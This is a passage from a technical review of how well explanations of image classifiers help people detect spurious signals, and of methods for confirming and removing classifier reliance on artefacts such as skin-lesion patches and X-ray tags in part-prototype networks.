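Larger studies of examples have set people an easier task, which is to decide whether a classifier's answer is correct. For *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) analysed answers from 320 members of the public. Each participant saw an image, the classifier's label and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three training images of the predicted class that were closest in latent space. These are the shares of correct judgements:

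| Additional explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heatmap (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap (extremal perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The training images helped most on ImageNet, where people know what most of the objects look like. When the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, for example, the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacked. On dog breeds, the training images made people less accurate. The nearest examples often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the correct one, and most participants couldn't see the difference.

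The classifier was wrong on about two thirds of the images, because Nguyen and colleagues had altered one third to fool it and chosen another third that it misclassified without alteration. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, better than any group did on dogs. On unaltered dog photographs, people shown the nearest examples were right 82.9% of the time, after weighting by how often each kind of case occurs in practice. The classifier alone reached 81.1% when a simple confidence threshold decided which labels to accept.

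Everyone in Nguyen and colleagues' study saw three random training images of the predicted class before each question. The figures therefore measure what the nearest images add to random ones, and probably underestimate the value of examples in general. In a small follow-up with machine learning researchers, six people who saw the nearest images were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for five who saw heatmaps.

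Part-prototype networks did not solve the problem. For *HIVE*, researchers at Princeton University ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, people saw an explanation of a single prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to choose the right one, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The table shows the results for photographs of birds. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of an image and displays it as a heatmap.

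| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions whichever explanation they saw. *HIVE* attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. ProtoPNet did somewhat better than the others. People believed its right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, while for ProtoTree the difference was only 3 points. The last column covers only images that the networks classified correctly, and *HIVE* does not report how people did with the prototype networks' mistakes on that task.

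Davoodi and colleagues object that *HIVE* did not present the networks as they really work. It hid the similarity scores, for example. *HIVE* simplified the displays because people in its pilot studies found the originals overwhelming. ProtoTree's tree has 511 decision points, and participants had to judge only the last two on each path. The full displays might have been more informative to an expert, but probably not to the online workers in this study.

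Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would give up explanations only for a classifier that was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting and 10.9 points in a high-risk one. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat doctors' satisfaction with a display as evidence that it helps them find mistakes.

None of these studies tested for spurious signals. Finding one is likely to be harder than finding a wrong answer, because a classifier that uses a spurious signal is usually right on images from the collection it was trained on. A doctor who sees a benign mole, the label "benign" and three benign examples has no error to explain, so she has little reason to look for a patch in the images.

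### Medical students and heart recordings

People with relevant training might be better judges. Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *ProtoSSL*, which describes part-prototype networks for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Most such networks learn their prototypes from labelled data. ProtoSSL instead learns 1,000 recurring patterns from unlabelled ECGs, assigns them to diagnoses, and then replaces each pattern with a segment of a real recording.

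Seven final-year medical students assessed 20 test cases without knowing which network had produced each explanation. They judged whether each prototype was a good example of the diagnosis and a convincing match for the new ECG.

| Network | Good examples | Convincing matches | AUC on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoSSL | 91.4% | 82.9% | 0.881 |
| Network trained directly on labels | 66.4% | 67.9% | 0.900 |

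All seven people must have favoured ProtoSSL on both questions, because the p-value for both differences was 0.0156, the smallest this test can give with seven people. The network with the less convincing prototypes was slightly more accurate. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels may favour patterns that help with classification but are not clear examples of the diagnosis.

A spurious signal fits that description, so prototypes that experts reject would be a sensible place to look for one. The students' approval is weaker evidence that a prototype contains no spurious signal. ProtoSSL chooses a diagnosis's prototypes by comparing how strongly each pattern responds to recordings with and without the diagnosis, relative to the variation within each group. If one hospital's equipment left a distinctive artifact in its recordings, and most patients with the diagnosis came from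 that hospital, the artifact would also score well. A student could then approve of the heartbeat in the resulting prototype and miss the artifact.

Song and colleagues included only cases that both networks classified correctly, and they say their results measure acceptability rather than clinical usefulness. The study shows that medical students consider some prototypes much better than others. It does not show that they can recognise when a network classifies a case correctly for the wrong reason.

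### Traces of the camera

Expertise does not help people find a signal that no one can see. Hoffmann and colleagues had planted their signal, but in *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for similar correlations in standard datasets.

They found these correlations both in how images are processed and in how people take them. In ImageNet, compression settings are weakly associated with the class. In a huge collection of captioned web pictures, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and pictures of birds differ from pictures of kitchens in exposure time. Each setting leaves slight traces in the pixels that a network can use to narrow down what the picture shows.

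One of their tests applies directly to displays of nearest neighbours. They classified each test image by the labels of the training images closest to it in latent space. In one condition, the training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and the others had a different one. In the other condition, only the training images of the wrong classes shared its compression. If compression did not affect a network's latent representations, accuracy would be the same in both conditions.

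Stojnić and colleagues tested a network trained on computer-generated pictures. Its accuracy differed by 2.0 percentage points when they varied the compression and by 6.1 points when they varied how they resized the images. They describe this as comparable to training on the original ImageNet. So traces of compression and resizing affect which examples count as nearest, but only mildly in an ordinary network.

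Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet, varying how likely images in each class were to have that class's own JPEG setting. As this link became stronger, the networks became more sensitive to compression. They also became more sensitive to resizing and the make of the camera, which the researchers had not linked to the classes. When the link was at full strength, images from two example classes were almost completely mixed in latent space but separated by their JPEG settings. A display of nearest neighbours from that network would mostly show images with the same compression, and a viewer would have to guess what they had in common.

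Listing the camera, the file's compression and the hospital beside each example, where those records exist, would make some invisible signals visible. Developers can also reduce a model's sensitivity to traces without finding a particular one. When Stojnić and colleagues varied the colours of training images, blurred some and turned others grey, the models became far less sensitive to both processing and camera traces.

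### Searching without examples

Several newer methods look for unsuspected associations automatically and give a person a list of words instead of a set of pictures, so the person does not have to work out what the pictures share.

Before its main causal tests, *UNMASK* screens each candidate cue for a text classifier on training texts that contain the cue but do not have the label it usually goes with. Suppose film reviews that mention a certain director are usually positive. If the classifier labels as positive 20 of 100 negative reviews that mention the director, but only 5 of 100 reviews in a comparison group without the name, it is probably using the name. The screen is efficient but needs counterexamples, so it could not test the coloured patches in the ISIC archive, where no malignant image has one.

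*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* by Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) describes BEE, a method designed for data without counterexamples. It uses a model such as CLIP, which represents images and words in the same latent space. BEE sets a classifier's initial weights for each class to the vector for the class's name, then trains the classifier on labelled images. If the weights for "fire truck" move towards the vector for "firemen", the classifier has learned to associate the two.

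To find such words, BEE captions the training images, extracts phrases from the captions and removes those that describe a class. It then gives each remaining phrase *c* a score for each class *k*:

*s* = *w*ₖ · *c* − minⱼ (*w*ⱼ · *c*)

Here *w*ₖ is the list of trained weights for class *k*, and the second term is the phrase's similarity to the class it fits least. A high score means the phrase is much closer to class *k* than to some other class.

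Păduraru and colleagues checked some of the results with generated pictures. The classifier recognised all 1,000 pictures of a peafowl. When they asked the image generator for "firemen and a peafowl", the classifier labelled only 5.3% of the pictures as peafowl and 93.4% as fire trucks. Adding firemen may change other things about a picture, such as the size of the bird, so this test is less controlled than adding a tag to an X-ray. But the effect is so large that the firemen almost certainly influence the classifier's decisions.

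Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) search for associations in image retrieval with a method they call *SPELUNKA*. It captions a collection of images and compares how often each item appears in the top search results with how often it appears in the whole collection. In a collection of faces, for example, smiling people were over-represented in one model's results for "good".

Captions contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues show that these need not reverse the result. If the captioner mentions an item in a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of those that don't, then

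observed difference = (α − β) × true difference.

Suppose 30% of all faces and 50% of the top results are smiling, and the captioner mentions a smile in 80% of smiling faces and 10% of the others. The captions will then mention smiles for 31% of all faces and 45% of the top results. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 14 but stays in the same direction. The proof assumes that the captioner is equally reliable for both sets of images, which may not be true if the top results show the item more clearly.

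In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) isolate the parts of a recording that explain the classifier's decisions and caption them with several audio-language models. A language model then extracts recurring concepts from the captions for people to review.

All these methods depend on a person or program being able to name the signal. A captioner might mention firemen or a coloured sticker, but it is very unlikely to mention a JPEG setting. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested a search that cuts images into segments and groups the segments into concepts. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples, and did not work for the stripes or the blur. This result also makes it less certain that ProtoMask, which relies on newer segmentation software, would give a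 coloured patch its own rectangle.

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for candidate spurious correlations inside the network. They break down a vision transformer's calculations into thousands of features and estimate how strongly each one affects others. They treat a feature as spurious if it strongly influences a class but rarely appears with that class in a mixture of three datasets. This identified graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier researchers had found.

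This definition works only if the spurious signal is rare in the comparison data. If a classifier relied on coloured patches and the method used only ISIC images to measure how often they appear, the patches would have a strong influence and often accompany benign lesions, so the method would label them causal. The method also still relies on people looking at examples, because they have to interpret each feature from the images that activate it most.

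Another option is to generate a counterfactual image, a version of the original that the classifier puts in a different class. Delzer and Bender explain that if the change involves a feature with no causal link to the classes, the classifier may have learned a shortcut. For example, an edited face might be classified as "smiling" because its watermark is different. The change has to be large enough to see, because a network may also change its answer in response to noise that looks meaningless to a person. Counterfactuals don't need a vocabulary, and they isolate what changed better than a pair of similar photographs does, but someone still has to judge whether the change is legitimate.

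### How examples can narrow the search

The experiments with ordinary users give little reason to think that seeing a few examples beside a decision will help people notice a signal they did not suspect. But researchers have found signals they were not looking for by examining prototypes and groups of similar decisions, including the padding around aeroplane pictures, the watermark on cartons and the black bar in tissue images.

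In these cases, a method reduced thousands of decisions to a few groups, and someone then inspected the groups for faults. An auditor in this position has a better chance of finding a fault than a doctor with one patient and three examples, because the auditor can compare prototypes from different classes. A patch that appears in many benign prototypes but no malignant ones is much easier to notice than a patch in one picture.

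Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing an image that contains the signal. The auditor can also do this without knowing the signal in advance, if the signal is common. In the ISIC archive, 46% of benign images have a patch, so a random selection of five benign images will include at least one with a patch about 95% of the time. If only 2% had one, the auditor would need 149 images for the same chance.

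The number of examples also affects how strong the evidence is. If a display shows benign training images selected without regard to patches, three images will all have a patch about 10% of the time (0.46³), and ten images will all have one about 0.04% of the time. Three matching patches are therefore weak evidence that the classifier treats patches as important, while ten are hard to explain by chance.

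An auditor could check whether a feature is more common among the selected examples than in the whole class, as Parent and colleagues do for search results. Even if the patch is more common, this might be because it tends to appear beside moles that look alike in other ways. The comparison would give the auditor a specific suspicion, which someone could test by editing the images.

Examples are more useful for raising suspicions than for removing them. Testing an odd feature that turns out to be harmless only wastes time, but a classifier whose examples look fine may still rely on a signal that is rare, invisible, or that the auditor took for normal equipment. No one knows how often auditors miss such signals, because the researchers who found the padding, the watermark and the black bar were experts testing explanation methods, and they could report only the signals they noticed.

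## From a suspicious prototype to proof of reliance and a corrected model

An auditor who finds a coloured patch among a classifier's benign prototypes learns that patches accompany benign lesions in the training data, but not yet whether the classifier relies on them. In this section, a prototype is a stored vector or channel of a part-prototype network. Users see it as one or more regions of training images.

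### Artefacts that are visible but unused

PIP-Net first learns its prototypes without class labels, then learns which of them count towards which class. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, trained it on skin lesions and on three collections of bone X-rays. Some of the prototypes from the first stage showed markers, tags and empty background, but ended up with no weight for either class, so they added nothing to any score. Someone who saw only the pictures might wrongly conclude that the classifier uses hospital tags.

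A prototype with a weight of zero has no effect on the classifier's decision. If the weight is above zero, the classifier still may not rely on the artefact in the picture, because something else may have produced the match. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that the regions ProtoPNet and ProtoTree display are often not the ones that produce the match.

Correlations in a classifier's outputs can also mislead. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, studied classifiers that recognise 40 attributes of faces. They altered each photograph until the score for one attribute fell, usually by 0.6, and then checked how much the scores for other attributes had changed. Their measure is

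relative change = change in the other score / change in the first score,

so 1 means that the two scores fall together and 0 means that the second is unaffected.

"Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in both the training labels and the predictions, but their relative change was low, so the classifiers were not using the same features for both. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were weakly correlated but had a high relative change, so someone who looked only at correlations would have suspected the wrong pair.

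### Changing the artefact and nothing else

Changing only the artefact in an image and measuring the change in output can confirm that the classifier relies on it. The spurious score is a test of this kind, as was the 2021 experiment with coloured patches pasted beside cancers.

Penzel and Denzler make the change gradually and average the size of the resulting changes in output:

score = (1/*n*) Σ |slope of the output at step *x*|,

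where the sum runs over *n* equally spaced steps. A simple before-and-after comparison can miss an effect that reverses. Their example is a classifier that estimates age while software turns a young person's hair from brown to grey to white. Grey hair may make the person seem older, but fully white hair may make them seem young again, because some young people bleach theirs. If the probability of "young" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and returns to 0.9 over ten steps, the before-and-after difference is 0, but the average change is 8 percentage points per step.

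To test skin lesion classifiers, Penzel and Denzler gradually blended coloured patches into ten melanoma images, using five different patches for each. They compared networks trained without patches with networks trained with patches in half of the benign images. The table shows the average change in output per step, in percentage points.

| Network | Trained without patches | Trained with patches |
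|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.061 | 0.531 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.018 | 0.495 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.001 | 0.519 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.016 | 0.208 |

The first column is a control. Pasting a patch also makes a picture look odd and may hide some skin, but it hardly changed the outputs of networks trained without patches. The large changes in the second column must therefore come mostly from what those networks learned about patches. On average, the patches changed the prediction from melanoma to benign for every network in the second column except ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

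Penzel and Denzler also test whether each response is systematic by comparing the score with scores from shuffled outputs. A response can pass this test and still be too small to matter. In their cat and dog experiment, the network trained on dark cats responded significantly to background brightness, but by only 0.006 points per step, compared with 1.09 for fur colour.

The result for one image may not apply to another. In a test of classifiers that label faces as young or old, greying one person's hair often changed the answer, but greying another's almost never did, possibly because visible make-up already marked the second person as young. The result may also not apply to a later version of the network. During the training of one DenseNet, the hair edit changed the answer at 86 of 101 checkpoints but not at the other 15, although the network classified the original photograph correctly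 after every round of training. An auditor should test several images, and test again after any retraining.

Someone must already suspect the artefact, as Penzel and Denzler acknowledge, but prototypes can supply the suspicion.

### When the edit changes more than intended

A coloured patch is easy to paste, but many other features are hard to change on their own. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) combined two existing image generators into *RoentMod*, a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray. They used it to test whether classifiers treat one disease as evidence of another. If adding a lung mass raises the score for a hernia, the classifier may have learned only that the patient is ill.

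All four classifiers tested showed this pattern. In Ark+, a large model trained on many collections of X-rays, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentiles. In ElixrB, another large model, the scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentiles when the tool added other conditions.

These figures call for caution because the tool may have changed more than the requested disease. Two radiologists each assessed 400 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic. For the six conditions that Cooke and colleagues kept, the requested disease appeared in 89% to 99% of the edits. However, an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of the images to which the tool was meant to add fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other conditions.

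Suppose 40% of the edits that add a hernia also enlarge the heart. A perfect classifier would then report an enlarged heart in 40% of the edited images, and someone who assumed that only the hernia had changed would mistake this for a shortcut. Some of the reported increases for enlarged hearts are probably correct readings of the images. Visible changes can't explain the increases for every disease, because the radiologists saw few unrequested signs of most others. But Cooke and colleagues note that the edits may also contain changes that people can't see.

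To correct the problem, they also trained a new classifier on real and edited X-rays together. Its AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a classifier trained on the same real images alone. On images from other hospitals, its AUC was higher for five of six diseases. The new classifier mostly stopped treating one disease as evidence of another, but it tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present, because every edit had added a single disease.

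### Disabling prototypes in medical classifiers

Part-prototype networks allow a more direct correction. Each prototype affects the answer only through its class weights, so setting those weights to zero disables the prototype without retraining.

Nauta and colleagues tried this with PIP-Net on the ISIC images. Using existing outlines of the coloured patches, they counted a prototype as related to the patches if at least 20% of the regions where it appeared overlapped one, and found 43 such prototypes. They tested the network before and after disabling these prototypes, using the same 361 cancers as in the 2021 experiment, with and without pasted patches. The table shows the share of correct answers.

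| Test images | Original network | Patch prototypes disabled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Malignant, no patch | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

Pasting a patch into the cancer images cut the original network's accuracy on them from 67.0% to 9.1%, which proves that the network relied on the patches. After the correction, a pasted patch lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points, or about 13 of the 361 images, compared with about 209 before. By this measure, disabling the prototypes removed about 94% of the effect.

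It also seems to have worked better than changing the training data. In 2021, researchers painted skin over the patches before training, but the resulting classifier still lost about 33 points when they pasted patches beside cancers. The two experiments used different networks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The benign images with patches remained easy to classify, even though the average number of prototypes contributing to each decision fell from 13.6 to 2.6. The network had learned other signs of a benign lesion but hadn't needed them to classify these images.

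When Nauta and colleagues looked through the prototypes for the hip X-rays, by contrast, they noticed that 20 of the 42 that counted towards "fracture" responded only to one camera angle. Hospital staff use this angle in the emergency room for patients who can't move, and many of those patients have a broken hip. When they disabled these prototypes, the network gave a score of zero to both classes for about half of the images taken from that angle.

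A score of zero means that PIP-Net abstains. This is safer than a confident answer based on the camera angle, but a hospital would then get no answer for many of its most urgent cases. The example also shows that prototypes can reveal a problem nobody had planted, though the researchers had advice from a trauma surgeon and examined every relevant prototype.

For other problems, it may be better to correct the data than the network. One prototype for ankle fractures showed casts and splints, which appear only in follow-up X-rays that the researchers had meant to exclude. They suggest using the prototype to find these images and removing them before retraining.

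All four tasks had only two classes. PIP-Net can't be corrected this way if it hasn't learned the task, as with the 12 chest X-ray labels for which Wienholt and colleagues got no usable predictions.

### Training the network to forget

Disabling a prototype doesn't stop the network from learning a similar one if someone trains it further. ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, is meant to prevent this in ProtoPNet. It works in rounds:

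1. For each prototype, the user sees the training images that activate it most strongly, with the matching regions marked.
2. If a region shows an artefact, the program cuts it out and stores its latent vector in a list of forbidden examples, either for one class or for all of them. The user can also mark good regions, which go into a list of valued examples.
3. The program trains the network further with two additional losses, and the next round begins.

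The process ends when the user finds no more artefacts. The two losses are

- forgetting loss = (1/*v*) Σ max act(*p*, *f*)
- remembering loss = −(1/*v*) Σ min act(*p*, *g*)

Both sums run over the *v* classes, and act is ProtoPNet's similarity score. For each class, the first loss uses the prototype *p* and forbidden example *f* that are most similar, and training makes them less similar. The second uses the prototype and valued example *g* that are least similar, and training makes them more similar.

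Suppose a benign prototype is at a squared distance of 0.1 from a forbidden coloured patch, which gives a similarity of 2.40. If there are two classes and the other has no forbidden patches, the forgetting loss is 1.20. If training moves the prototype to a squared distance of 2, the similarity falls to 0.41 and the loss to about 0.20. The loss doesn't force the similarity to zero, so a prototype can still partly resemble the patch if that helps classification enough.

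Bontempelli and colleagues first tested the method on five bird species, adding coloured squares to the training images of three of them. After feedback on one example of each square, the network did as well on normal photographs as one trained without squares. A rival method, IAIA-BL, which penalises prototypes for responding outside areas people have outlined, did not reach this level even with outlines for every training image.

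The next experiment used photographs whose natural backgrounds were misleading. Over three rounds of correction, the average F1 score for five species rose from 0.56 to 0.62. Correcting one artefact sometimes led the network to learn another. For example, after the user rejected a prototype of tree branches for one species, the network learned a prototype of a chain.

The last test was recognising COVID-19 in chest X-rays, with training and test images from different collections. Correcting the network raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54. If this is the average over the two classes, as in the first bird experiment, a classifier that labelled every test image positive would also score about 0.26. The original network overpredicted COVID-19, so it may have been little better than such a classifier. The corrected network had learned something useful but was still far from accurate. The feedback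 covered only obvious mistakes, such as prototypes showing areas outside the body, and feedback from a radiologist might have improved the network more.

In these experiments, Bontempelli and colleagues turned off projection because it tended to pull prototypes towards the artefacts. The corrected prototypes were therefore no longer exact copies of anything in the training data.

### Choosing among equally accurate classifiers

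Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid retraining the network after each piece of feedback. A Rashomon set contains all models of a given type that are nearly as good as the best one. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps ProtoPNet's feature extractor and prototypes fixed and describes all the sets of class weights whose training loss is close to the minimum, which in most of their experiments meant up to 10% above it.

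With everything else fixed, finding the best weights *w*\* is an ordinary logistic regression, whose loss is shaped like a single bowl. Near the bottom, changing the weights by δ adds approximately

extra loss ≈ ½ δᵀ*H*δ,

where *H* is the Hessian, the same matrix of curvatures that influence functions use. The weights that stay below the limit form an ellipsoid around *w*\*. To remove a prototype, the user requires its weight to be zero. This cuts the ellipsoid with a plane, and any point in the cross-section is an acceptable classifier. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, the program tells the user that it can't remove the prototype without losing too much accuracy.

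Suppose two prototypes of one class each have a weight of 1, and the limit on extra loss is 0.1. They usually respond to the same images, so *H* has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Setting the first weight to zero and leaving the second unchanged adds 0.5 to the loss, which exceeds the limit. If the second weight also rises to 1.9, the extra loss is only 0.095, so Proto-RSet can remove the first prototype. If the prototypes responded independently, the off-diagonal entries would be 0. Changing the second weight then could not offset the added loss, and Proto-RSet could not remove the first prototype within the limit.

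The same thing happens in real networks. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, fairly different one. Across 18 combinations of dataset and feature extractor, computing the set took less than 20 minutes, and each removal took at most a few seconds.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method with online workers. They added coloured squares to the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet that ended up with 1,509 prototypes. They judged 27 of these to be clearly based on the squares. The workers had to find and remove such prototypes.

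The researchers excluded 20 of the 51 people who finished because they had found at most two of the 27 or removed more than two prototypes that came from images without squares. The other 31 removed an average of 80.8 prototypes in 33.6 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computation. ProtoPDebug took 93.7 minutes of computation to apply the same feedback. Accuracy on photographs without squares fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points with Proto-RSet, and by 6.4 points when the researchers set the removed prototypes' weights to zero without adjusting the other weights.

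The study shows that people without training can use the tool, but the instructions told them exactly what to look for.

Donnelly and colleagues also compared the two methods on the feedback of one participant who had found all 27 prototypes. With ProtoPDebug, 21 prototypes, or 6.3% of those the corrected network used, still mostly showed squares. With Proto-RSet, 7 did, or 0.5%. The percentages exaggerate the difference because the network from ProtoPDebug used far fewer prototypes, but Proto-RSet still has a clear advantage in the raw counts. The participant hadn't marked those 7 prototypes and could still remove them. ProtoPDebug only penalises artefacts, so marking them again might not eliminate them.

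### Whether the reliance goes with the prototype

Removing a prototype guarantees only that similarity to it no longer affects the classifier's decision. The feature extractor still detects the artefact, and other prototypes may also respond to it.

The two prototypes in the example could replace each other because they usually respond to the same images. Both may respond to smooth borders, but they might also both respond to coloured patches. Suppose the remaining prototype's picture shows a smooth border, and a patch just outside the box adds 0.5 to its similarity. At a weight of 1, the patch contributes 0.5 points to "benign" through this prototype. After the removal raises the weight to 1.9, it contributes 0.95, so part of the reliance on patches has moved from the suspicious prototype to one that looks harmless.

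Proto-RSet is especially vulnerable to this problem because it selects the new weights by their loss on the original training data, where the artefact still predicts the label. For the same reason, it is most likely to reject a removal when the classifier depends heavily on the artefact.

This may have happened in Donnelly and colleagues' own test on skin lesions. They identified 10 of 21 prototypes that either duplicated another or did not focus on the lesion. Proto-RSet removed nine of them, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%, but the tool blocked the removal of the tenth. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They take this as a sign that blocking the removal was correct. But if the training and test images share a spurious correlation, removing a prototype that depends on it would also lower test accuracy. Editing the images would show which explanation is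 correct.

The accuracies in the user study also don't show whether any reliance on the squares remained, because the test photographs had no squares. A direct test would place one species' square beside a bird of another species and check whether the model's answer changes. The PIP-Net experiment on skin lesions did something very similar, so its remaining gap of 3.6 points is the best evidence here that disabling prototypes can remove most of the reliance.

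Nauta and colleagues may have succeeded partly because they did not refit the remaining weights, so no other prototype gained influence. PIP-Net's design may also have helped. Its channels compete for activation at each location even when disabled, so a coloured patch still activates the disabled prototypes, which leaves little activation for the others.

Disabling prototypes without refitting the final layer, however, may leave the network with too little evidence, as in the hip X-rays. Nauta and colleagues suggest refitting that layer afterwards, and cite earlier work in which researchers refitted the final layer of ordinary networks on a small set of images without the spurious correlation. For the ISIC archive, the obvious choice would be images without patches.

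Removal is also imprecise if one prototype responds to several things, such as coloured patches and pale skin, because disabling it discards both. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) describe a way to split such a prototype in PIP-Net. The user sorts some of its regions into two groups, and the program copies the channel and trains each copy to respond to one group. They developed the method to make prototypes easier to understand, but after the split a user could also disable only the copy that responds to patches.

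### Better explanations without better behaviour

A correction can also improve the explanations users see more than it improves the classifier. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a study of explanation-guided learning, which uses human annotations of the relevant part of each image during training. Their explanations were heatmaps rather than prototypes, but whether the classifier improves as much as its explanations is also a question for ProtoPDebug and IAIA-BL.

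They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three spurious signals: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that matched the class, or a colour tint over the whole image. The signal matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They then compared two approaches. One penalises the network when its heatmap highlights anything outside the clothing. The other also trains the network on copies of the images that show only the clothing.

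Dembinsky and colleagues measured behaviour by testing the networks on images in which the signal no longer predicted the class. They also compared accuracy on images showing only the clothing with accuracy on images showing only the signal. They measured how sensible the explanations looked by calculating the share of each heatmap's total weight that fell on the clothing.

Penalising the heatmaps increased that share by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on the images with a random signal by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heatmaps less. The penalties did poorly even though the researchers had set each one to the strength that gave the best accuracy on this same test.

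In one case, a combination of methods improved accuracy, made the network rely more on the clothing and made the heatmaps look much better. But the new heatmaps were worse at identifying the pixels that affected the network's answer. Dembinsky and colleagues think the heatmaps shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour did, and so hid some of its remaining reliance on the square.

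Prototypes might mislead in the same way after a correction. In ProtoPDebug's test on natural backgrounds, the share of the prototypes' activation that fell on the birds rose from about 0.7 to 0.88, while the F1 score rose by only 0.06. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but only the F1 score is based on the classifier's decisions.

Training on the relevant part alone works best when software can separate that part from the signal. It helped with the coloured squares and with strongly correlated backgrounds, but much less with the colour tint, which also covers the clothing. It would therefore be reasonable to try it on the coloured patches in the ISIC archive, where software could cut out the lesion, but not on differences in compression or lighting.
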